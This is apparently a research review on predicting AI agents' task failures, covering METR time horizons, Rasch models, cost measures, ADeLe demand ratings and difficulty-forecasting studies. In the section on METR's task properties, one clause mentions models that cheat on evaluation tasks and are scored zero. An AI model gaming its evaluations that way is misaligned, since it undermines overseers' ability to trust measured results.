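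Human time meets the second condition well, since most people have some idea of how long a job takes. The trend in human time has also been fairly regular over several orders of magnitude. Human time meets the first condition less well each year, because few people will spend weeks on a programming task without AI help just to be timed.

Sufficiency is the most doubtful of the four. If human time were sufficient, it wouldn't matter which two-hour tasks a tester picked. A person may take two hours to write a function that has to pass a given set of tests, and just as long to work out why customers abandon an online form and propose a remedy. The first task is clean, meaning that the goal is explicit and a program can check the result. The second is fuzzy, because part of the work is deciding what a good result would be.

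Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of clean two-hour tasks and 30% of fuzzy ones. On a benchmark where nine tenths of the two-hour tasks are clean, it succeeds 66% of the time, so its time horizon appears to be above two hours. In an office where three tenths are clean, it succeeds 42% of the time, and its horizon is below two hours. Benchmark designers tend to prefer clean tasks because they are easier to mark, so the time horizons they measure will be too long for ordinary work if fuzziness makes tasks harder for models than for people.

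METR found that the AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when it was checked automatically. Two of the new tasks in November depended on judgment. In one, models had to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

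Human time also leaves much of the variation in success unexplained among METR's original, mostly clean tasks. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it solved about a third every time and another third never. A forecaster who knew only the length would give each task a 0.5 chance of success, for a Brier score of 0.25. If the remaining third each had a 50% chance, a forecaster who knew which group each task belonged to would score 0.083. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, since six runs per task can make a likely result look certain.

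Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the system either succeeded every time or failed every time. The expected figure would be about 60% if a system's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human and repeated runs were independent. So a system's chance of success varies from task to task in ways that length does not capture, though this doesn't show that anyone could have identified the difference beforehand.

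Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the kind of work matters too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These three figures would be stronger evidence if the tasks were of equal length, since monitoring jobs may be shorter.

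Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The difference is large. Models succeed about half the time on tasks that take people a few hours in OpenAI's figures and about a week in METR's. Some of this difference may be due to how each organisation counts hours. METR times people who are new to the project, which makes its times longer, and OpenAI's hours are estimates. But whatever the reason, if an hour of human work does not correspond to the same difficulty in both sets of tasks, a forecaster cannot apply a time horizon measured on one to the other.

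Price is a clearer case of an insufficient property. OpenAI's benchmark SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance programming jobs, each labelled with what the client paid. Price is easy to find out and understand, but it correlated only weakly with how difficult the jobs were for models. A client may pay a lot for an urgent but simple repair, and very little for a subtle one that affects few users.

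### Several properties, or cost

If no single property predicts difficulty well enough, forecasters can record several for each task. These might include the cost of the labour, how long a similar job takes from start to finish in real life, what somebody would pay for the result, and how much information a person had to supply when working on the task with an AI. Forecasters could then test which properties predict difficulty and look for a feature shared by the tasks with the largest prediction errors, which would be a good candidate for the next property to record.

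A list of properties is harder to interpret than a single number. Most people can say roughly how many of their tasks take two hours, so they notice when a benchmark is unrepresentative, but hardly anyone can do this for a combination of eight properties. A formula with eight inputs is also more likely to fit past results by chance.

One proposal replaces human time with the total cost of completing a task, including both human labour and AI use. If a programmer spends three hours at $100 an hour and uses $40 worth of an AI agent, the cost is $340. People can then work as they normally would, with whatever AI tools they like, which makes long tasks much easier to measure. When several people share a job, nobody has to decide whose hours count, and an expert's hour adds more to the total than a beginner's.

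Cost is an unstable measure of a task's difficulty because the price of AI work of a given quality keeps falling, and people change how much of a job they hand over. The same task would cost less next year without becoming any simpler. Keeping dated collections of tasks would partly fix this, for instance one with costs from the second quarter of 2026 and another from the first quarter of 2027.

Combined cost also brings back some of the circularity of item response theory. Suppose two tasks each take ten hours of unaided work, worth $1,000. If today's agents can do nine tenths of the first for $20, its combined cost drops to $120, while the second still costs $1,000 if agents can't help with it. The first task is cheaper because current models are good at it. Combined cost may well predict how next year's models will do, but it partly reflects past results, so it doesn't independently explain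 why the second task is harder.

METR has tried a different measure based on money, the *expenditure horizon*, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement on a project, and the AI is better value only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The measure counts staff, AI use and computing for experiments in dollars, and it gives credit for partial progress. But the result describes a model's performance on a single project, so it doesn't predict which other projects would be hard for the model.

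### Does ability have a scale?

Time horizons and item response theory both place models on a line, but critics object that capability has no natural scale, so readers can't assume that equal distances on the line are equal improvements. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. The same goes for models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

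The update looks more modest on a logarithmic scale, at about 1.3 doublings. There is a case for using this scale, because the time people need seems to grow by a constant factor with each step in difficulty. If it does, steady growth in ability will appear as exponential growth in the time horizon. The objection is that this assumes a way to measure difficulty in equal steps, and no measurement has established one.

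Item response theory doesn't settle the matter either. Its formula can be rewritten by replacing each ability with A = e^ability and each difficulty with D = e^difficulty:

chance of success = A/(A + D)

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability on the original scale | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability on the new scale (A) | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Chance on a task of difficulty 0 (D = 1) | 50% | 73% | 88% |

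On the original scale, the third model is as far ahead of the second as the second is ahead of the first. On the new scale, it is almost three times as far ahead. Both versions predict the same result for every model on every task, so no test could show that one is right and the other wrong.

The best reply is that a unit can have a definite meaning without being the one true unit of ability. In the Rasch model, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every task, easy or hard. Nguyen and Fithian calculated such abilities from METR's data and rescaled them. The results matched METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. Even people who distrust hours as a measure of difficulty can therefore read the straight line on METR's logarithmic plot as steady growth in the odds of success on METR's tasks.

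This reply works only as far as the Rasch model does. If tasks differ in discrimination, as Liu and colleagues allow, one unit of ability multiplies the odds by different amounts on different tasks. The odds of success on a set of programming tasks also don't measure ability in general. So the objection defeats claims that one model is twice as capable as another, unless the speaker names a unit such as hours, dollars or odds on particular tasks. It doesn't prevent forecasting, because a person deciding whether to give a model a task needs only its chance of success on that task, which is the same on either scale.

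## How well do task properties predict where models fail?

Several groups of researchers have measured how well task properties predict models' results. Forecasts are moderately good for *familiar* kinds of task, where the forecaster already has models' results on other tasks from the same benchmark, and noticeably worse for *unseen* kinds, where all the results come from other benchmarks.

### Uneven profiles

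Models' failures are harder to predict because models don't have the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as people. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out that employers take many basic abilities for granted. Someone hiring an accountant doesn't check whether the candidates can remember an instruction for an hour, because nearly all adults can. Employers can't make the same assumptions about AI systems. Language models hold far more factual knowledge than any person, yet systems that seem highly capable can still struggle to perceive and act in cluttered surroundings. Researchers call such a profile "jagged".

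Prunty and colleagues compare a model to a high jumper to explain what a useful profile would look like. We can predict whether an athlete will clear any given height if we know they can clear two metres, but not if we know only that they succeed in 85% of jumps at unknown heights. They add that a weaker system may be more useful than a stronger one if its failures are easier to predict.

An uneven profile can be perfectly predictable, as it is for the model that drops every carry. Researchers are still looking for task properties that predict current models' failures as well as the need to carry predicts that model's.

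### Cheap to check, with nothing new to invent

One hypothesis is that AI agents do best on software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check with few resources. An example is rewriting a program in another language when the new version must pass a full set of existing tests.

Easy checking could help in two ways. Developers can train models on tasks that are easy to check, because a program can mark millions of attempts. An agent can also run tests while it works and fix whatever fails, so a mistake does little lasting damage. On other tasks, an agent with poor judgment may never notice that it has gone wrong. Tasks that need new ideas are harder because an agent usually can't arrive at a new idea through small corrections.

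In spring 2026, one forecaster estimated that agents' 50% time horizon on these favoured tasks was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and thought a factor of well over 100 was plausible. The forecaster had earlier expected a factor of about four. For the public models of March 2026, the new estimate meant a horizon of between a month and several years. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, the horizon seemed to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. These estimates rest largely on demonstrations and personal experience, which are more likely to include striking successes than a random sample would be.

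The forecaster also expected that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on the favoured tasks would be years or decades, while the 90% horizon would be only hours or days. Human time would then be a poor guide to which of these tasks a model will fail. If the 50% horizon is two working years, or about 4,000 hours, and the 90% horizon is two working days, or 16 hours, task length has to double about eight times for the chance of success to fall from 90% to 50%. In the earlier example of a time-horizon curve, where β was 1, it had to double only a little over two times.

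A rival explanation is that these tasks are shorter than they look. We could measure a task's length by the smallest time T such that many people could finish it if each worked for only T and then handed over to a newcomer, rather than by how long one person would take to do it all. Someone who joins the rewriting project can pick one failing test, see how the original program behaves, fix the new version and leave. A job that would take one person a year might therefore have a T of a few days. Searching for security flaws also divides well, since different people can look in different places. On this measure, agents may have a fairly ordinary horizon even on the tasks where they look most impressive. People working this way would probably also produce code that is hard to maintain and full of mistakes in the parts the tests don't cover, and programs that agents have rewritten have similar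 faults.

These explanations lead to different predictions about tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide, such as a design in which every part depends on every other. Agents should do well on such tasks if their success depends on ease of checking. If it depends on divisibility instead, more training on checkable tasks will help less than we would expect from the successes so far.

The alternative measure, T, could become very small for almost any task if the supply of people were unlimited, so one suggestion is to cap total labour at about 100 times what the task normally takes. Agents read notes so quickly that they may be better than people at taking over half-finished work, in which case the T for a team of people might overstate how long an agent needs to work without a handover. T may describe agents more consistently than ordinary human time does, but it is harder to translate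 into practical consequences, since few managers know how their projects would go with a new employee every three days.

### Twenty-five properties and little signal

Researchers looked for properties of METR's tasks that explain why agents do better on some than on others of the same length. They had GPT-5.4 explore each task's environment, with the same tools an agent would have, and grade the task on about 25 properties. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can easily check its exact score, whether dead ends are likely, whether the task resembles common training material, whether it needs a new idea, and whether a team could split it up.

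The analysis then compared these grades with a *residual*, the difference between a model's actual success rate on a task and the rate its time-horizon curve predicts. If the curve predicts 50% and the model succeeds in five runs out of six, the residual is 33 percentage points. The analysis averaged the residuals over four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

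The result was mostly null. The three properties that the tester had named in advance as the most promising all had small effects, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. One of the three properties was a version of the hypothesis above, combining solutions that are easy to check with no need for new ideas. In a wider set, only one property reached statistical significance, and only barely, on one of three measures. That property was whether an agent can solve the task by combining approaches it already knows.

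The most likely explanation is that METR's tasks are too similar, since a program can mark all of them and most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. If nearly every task is checkable, the collection can't show how much checkability matters. The grades may also have been poor, because GPT-5.4 didn't see model solutions, some of the definitions were vague, and a yes-or-no answer loses a lot of detail. The success rates contain errors too, because a model that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have solved honestly, and because some human timings are unreliable.

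The test was also demanding because it measured how much each property adds to a prediction already based on how long the task takes a person. A task that needs a new idea usually takes people longer, so the time-horizon curve may already account for part of that property's effect. The null result is therefore decent evidence against a simple rule that would improve on human time within METR's collection, though it is weak evidence about how a programming task differs from, say, a marketing plan.

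The tester still believed that agents have marked strengths and weaknesses, and guessed that they come from how close a task is to the training data and whether an agent can improve its result in small steps. Closeness to the training data is hard for a forecaster to use, because it depends on the model as much as on the task, and outsiders seldom know what a developer trained on.

### Predicting difficulty from the description

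In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) used a much wider range of tasks. A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent. They gathered results for 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including software engineering, mathematics, web browsing, cybersecurity and office work. The agents were 497 combinations of a model and a scaffold. From the results they calculated a Rasch difficulty for every task, then tried to predict it from information available before any agent starts. They rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark, so forecasts got no credit for predicting that one benchmark is harder than another.

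They compared four sets of features. The simplest was the length of the text describing the task and its environment. For the next two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote out some reasoning about the task without attempting it. An *embedding* turns this reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The *entropy* features record how uncertain a small open model is about each next token as it reads the same reasoning. If the small model gives token v the probability p(v), its entropy at that point is

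H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and it grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. The last set combined everything, with entropies from five small models and facts about the benchmark and the structure of the text. Krsteski and Meyer scored each forecast by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecast ranks the tasks exactly by difficulty and about 0 if the forecast is useless.

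| Features | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The combined features contain some information, but not much. In a further comparison using plain linear regression, the forecast correctly ordered 68% of pairs of tasks from the same benchmark when the benchmark was familiar and 60% when it was unseen, compared with 50% for guessing. The results also varied widely between unseen benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.295 and a standard deviation of 0.23, so the forecast was probably close to useless for some of them.

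A more flexible statistical method didn't improve predictions on unseen benchmarks. A *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had the highest correlation of the four methods on familiar benchmarks (0.475) and the lowest on unseen ones (0.130). It seems to have learned features of specific benchmarks, such as their phrasing, that don't help predict results on others.

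Even a weak forecast can be useful if it takes little compute. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that their forecast uses about one twenty-fifth of the tokens of running ten attempts at every task. A benchmark designer who already has results for some tasks could use it to sort new candidate tasks roughly by difficulty, but a manager deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular job would want a more accurate forecast.

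Measured difficulty partly reflects faults in the tasks. Krsteski and Meyer cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found serious problems with the tests or description in 59.4% of them. One task with missing information was much harder for agents than its description suggested, and another that had probably leaked into training data was easier. These examples show why even a perfect reading of a task's demands would give some wrong forecasts, since an agent can fail a simple task whose tests are broken. They can't show that the method detects such faults reliably, because they were chosen on the basis of a known audit.

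### When a good score says little about the tasks

Many researchers score forecasts by the *area under the curve* (AUC, or AUROC in full). This is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Forecasts that don't distinguish successes from failures score 0.5, and perfect forecasts score 1.

Krsteski and Meyer warn that the AUC can be high even if the forecaster uses no information about the tasks. Suppose a strong agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and a weak one on 10%, and both attempt every task. A forecaster that always predicts a 0.9 chance of success for the strong agent and 0.1 for the weak one gets an AUC of 0.9, because most successes belong to the strong agent and most failures to the weak one. In their data, giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task the average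 difficulty of its benchmark produced 0.806, although this method can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

This matters for interpreting *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026), which forecast results on four coding benchmarks and reported AUCs. The forecasts used more information than the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.6 read the problem, the tests that would mark the answer and a correct solution, and graded features such as how complex the required change is and how easily an agent could verify it. GPT-5.4 explored the *repository*, the code that the agent has to work on. The main forecast combined 15 of these grades in a linear formula for the task's difficulty, then put the difficulty and the agent's ability into the Rasch model.

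| Benchmark | Agent's average only | Graded features | Difficulty fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, familiar | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro, familiar | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| GSO, familiar | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, familiar | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| SWE-bench Pro, unseen | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| GSO, unseen | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

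The fair baseline is the "agent's average" column, because it already reflects which agents are strong. From that baseline, the graded features close 30% to 54% of the gap to the last column on familiar benchmarks, and a little under 40% on unseen ones. The forecasts therefore worsen less on unseen benchmarks than Krsteski and Meyer's do. But all four benchmarks consist of coding tasks, so the unseen ones differed less from the familiar ones than in Krsteski and Meyer's study. The method also estimates an agent's ability better than the simple average does, which may explain part of its lead on unseen benchmarks.

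Human-readable grades carried over to unseen benchmarks better than embeddings did. Adding embeddings to the grades helped slightly on three of the four familiar benchmarks but lowered the AUC on both unseen ones, from 0.696 to 0.674 and from 0.743 to 0.719.

Much of the forecast's success came from information that ordinary users don't have. On GSO, whose tasks are to make programs run faster, the graded features reached an AUC of 0.774 when Claude could read an expert's solution and 0.728 when it couldn't. With only the problem and the repository, the AUC was 0.713, no better than predicting from the agent's average. The method therefore suits benchmark designers, who have the solutions, better than users, who usually give an agent a job because there is no solution yet.

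### Rating the demands of a task

The most thorough attempt to describe tasks in advance is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rate every question on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand):

- Eleven scales cover general abilities, including attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, and modelling other people's minds.
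- Five cover knowledge, divided into everyday matters and the natural, social, formal and applied sciences.
- Two cover other things that make a question harder. *Atypicality* is how unusual the question is, and *volume* is how much work it contains.

A nineteenth number, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

A question can be demanding on one scale and undemanding on another. In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it might be level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Volume is a separate scale for the size of a task. Getting ten simple additions all right is much harder than getting one right, but the quantitative demand is the same. An earlier version of the paper, *General Scales Unlock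 AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), defines volume as proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Human time, the basis of METR's horizons, is therefore one of the 18 scales.

The levels are meant to have the same meaning on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question of level l, so nearly everybody can answer a level 1 question, one person in 100 a level 3 question, and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. More formally, the level is the smallest l for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people would include someone who answers correctly. (Zhou and colleagues write "highest" instead of "smallest", but a larger group always makes a right answer more likely, so there would be no highest level.) Zhou and colleagues haven't calibrated the scales by testing such groups, so these proportions are intended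 rather than measured.

For each scale, GPT-4o received a written guide describing each level, with three example questions for each, and rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question, and settled large disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The human raters helped write the paper, so people who know the guides less well might agree less.

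A model's *ability profile* comes from its results on the rated questions. For each scale, the procedure is as follows:

1. At each level, keep only the questions whose other demands are no higher than that level, so that the demand being studied is likely to be what makes them hard.
2. Calculate the share of these questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to these shares. The model's ability is the level at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

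For knowledge of natural science, 3,785 of the questions pass the first step. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in this area, so it should answer most of the level 3 questions and fewer than half of the level 5 questions.

This definition deals with part of the problem of choosing μ. Llama answered 62% of the 3,785 questions correctly. If somebody repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. Zhou and colleagues conclude that ability doesn't depend on the task distribution. That holds when the mixture of levels changes, but it may not when somebody replaces the questions within a level, for instance with others of the same rating that are further from the model's training data or that combine several demands.

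Profiles can explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, another mathematics benchmark. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, while a typical hard OlymMATH question has demands of around 4 or 5. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says that AI can reason, but only up to a point, and that researchers who disagreed about this had been using tests with very different demands.

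### How good the forecasts are

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each of 15 models to forecast its results, using only the 19 numbers describing each question. They compared these with a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, that they had fine-tuned to predict success from the full text of the question. They measured both the AUC and the *calibration error*, which sorts the forecasts into ten bands, from "0 to 10%" up to "90 to 100%", and averages the gap between the forecast and the actual success rate in each band.

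The 20 benchmarks contain 63 groups of questions, which allowed two tests on unseen kinds. In one, the forecaster had no results from the group it was predicting. In the other, it had none from the entire benchmark. The figures are averages over the 15 models:

| Forecasts from demand ratings | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of question | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Unseen group of questions | 0.81 | 0.02 |
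| Unseen benchmark | 0.75 | 0.04 |

On familiar kinds of question, the fine-tuned model had about the same AUC as the demand ratings but a larger calibration error, at 0.04. On unseen groups its AUC was 0.79, slightly behind the ratings, and on unseen benchmarks it fell much further. So 19 numbers with an understandable meaning predicted at least as well as a language model that could read the whole question, and their advantage was clearest where the questions were least familiar. Once the ratings existed, training on them took about four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the language model took around 300 hours on a graphics processor.

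Each forecaster covers only one model, so differences in strength between models can't raise its AUC. Distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones still can. GPT-4o answered 98.9% of the questions in a benchmark of date arithmetic and 27.2% of those in a chemistry benchmark. On an equal mixture of the two, a forecaster using only the benchmark each question came from would have an AUC of 0.88. Some of the 0.84 may therefore reflect differences between benchmarks. This is less of an objection to the results on unseen benchmarks, because there the forecaster has to infer from the ratings that the questions will be hard, which is useful. But ADeLe's figures still don't measure the same thing as the much lower correlations of Krsteski and Meyer, who removed all differences between benchmarks.

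The choice of questions also makes prediction easier. Zhou and colleagues excluded questions with long answers or more than one valid answer, and at a late stage dropped about 12% because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. The remaining questions are text-only and have definite answers. None requires an agent to work for hours, and none is a fuzzy task, the kind on which METR's agents did worse.

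ADeLe's collection is also old for the field. Its strongest model, OpenAI's o1, dates from December 2024 and already answered 84% of the questions correctly. Few questions were at level 5, and the best models still got a good share of them right, so some of the abilities in the profiles are extrapolated beyond the top of the scale. Current models would probably fail too few questions to show where their limits are. Zhou and colleagues say that the scales will need higher levels, and they designed the scales so that old results would remain valid when those levels are added.

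Another way to predict a model's failures is to use its own confidence rather than an outside forecast. Zhou and colleagues object that measuring this confidence usually requires running the model on the task first or having access to its internal workings, and that the resulting predictions are no better than those of outside forecasters.

### From questions to jobs

Prunty and colleagues adapted ADeLe's method to help organisations decide which work to give to AI. They defined their own 18 abilities, such as working memory, planning and social cognition, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate how much each of about 19,500 benchmark questions demands them. The two models' ratings for attention and for prospective memory (remembering to do something later) were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of at most 0.09, so the researchers dropped both abilities. The remaining 16 were hard to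 separate because a question that demands one ability often demands others, so the researchers merged them into eight.

Their model of success makes explicit something that ADeLe leaves to the random forest, namely how several demands combine. For each ability that a question requires, they take the margin by which the model's ability exceeds the demand. If abilities can compensate for one another, the average margin determines the chance of success. If the weakest ability is a bottleneck, the smallest margin does. Their formula has a setting that moves gradually between these cases:

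z = α − (1/τ) log(average of e^(−τ × margin))

Here α is a constant, and a logistic function turns z into a probability. When τ is close to zero, the formula gives the average margin, and when τ is very large, it gives the smallest. Suppose α is zero and a model exceeds one demand by 3 but falls short of another by 1. The average margin is 1, which gives a 73% chance of success, while the smallest margin is −1, which gives a 27% chance. A task description can therefore list every demand correctly and still lead to a bad forecast if the formula combines the margins in the wrong way.

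For the jobs, the researchers asked 410 employees in six fields, from warehousing to programming, to pick the most important abilities for their main activities and divide 100 points among them. An AI system's suitability for an activity is the geometric average of its abilities, weighted by these points, so abilities of 8 and 2 with equal weights give a suitability of 4. The profiles of the six AI systems varied more across abilities than across model families, and the employees' activities relied on much the same core abilities.

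The suitability score records how much each ability matters to an activity, but not how much of the ability is needed, so it doesn't forecast success. "Working with numbers" gets the same score whether the numbers have three digits or thirty. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the score only to choose where to run a trial. They would have preferred to rate real workplace tasks on the same scales as the benchmark questions, but most jobs have no suitable collection of tasks to rate.

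### Better descriptions or a moving target?

All the forecasts get worse on unseen kinds of task, which has two main interpretations. The optimistic one is that researchers don't yet describe tasks well enough, and better descriptions will eliminate the drop in accuracy. The pessimistic one is that difficulty depends on how each model was trained, so any description that works for today's models will fail for the next ones.

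Several results support the optimistic reading. Ge and colleagues' forecasts never got worse, and usually improved, as they added information about the task. Graded features and demand ratings carried over to new benchmarks better than embeddings or a model trained on raw text, which suggests that they capture something more general than a benchmark's style. Zhou and colleagues' forecasts were worse on new benchmarks, which they attribute partly to gaps in the training data, because many benchmarks contain combinations of demands that no other benchmark has. They expect a better-chosen set of questions to make forecasts for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar ones, but haven't tested this.

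Largely the same tasks are also hard for different models. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, giving each task a single difficulty, shared by all 497 agents, raised the AUC from 0.715 to 0.937. A shared difficulty would fit much less well if each model failed on different tasks. A good enough description of a task might capture this shared difficulty. But agents may also fail on the same tasks because the tests are broken, or because their developers trained them on similar data. If similar training data is the cause, the set of hard tasks could change when the training does.

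The changes that training has already caused support the pessimistic reading. In ADeLe's profiles, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, quantitative reasoning and modelling other minds, even when they were small. If developers train hardest on tasks that programs can mark, the favoured tasks of spring 2026 are easy for models partly because of that choice. The weak results on METR's tasks fit the pessimistic and optimistic readings equally well, because the tasks were so similar and the grades so rough.

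Both readings can be right, as with the model that drops carries. If its developer trains it to carry, "contains a carry" still describes a sum accurately but no longer predicts where the model fails. A forecaster needs both a good description of the task and recent evidence of how the model responds to it. ADeLe separates the two by keeping its question ratings fixed while researchers measure a new profile for each model.

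The drop on unseen benchmarks concerns new tasks, so it can't show whether the predictions hold for new models. To test that directly, researchers would estimate task difficulties from one generation of models, record forecasts for a later generation, and compare the forecasts with the results. None of these researchers did this. Zhou and colleagues train a separate forecaster on each model's own results, Krsteski and Meyer pool agents from 2023 to 2026, and Ge and colleagues' method can't be applied to a language model that is missing from its data.

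Until somebody runs that test, task properties are safer to use for choosing among tasks for an already tested model than for predicting where a new release will fail. Retesting each release is affordable for short questions but costs more for agents. Ge and colleagues put one run of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, and its 500 tasks are short compared with the week-long jobs that people now want to forecast.
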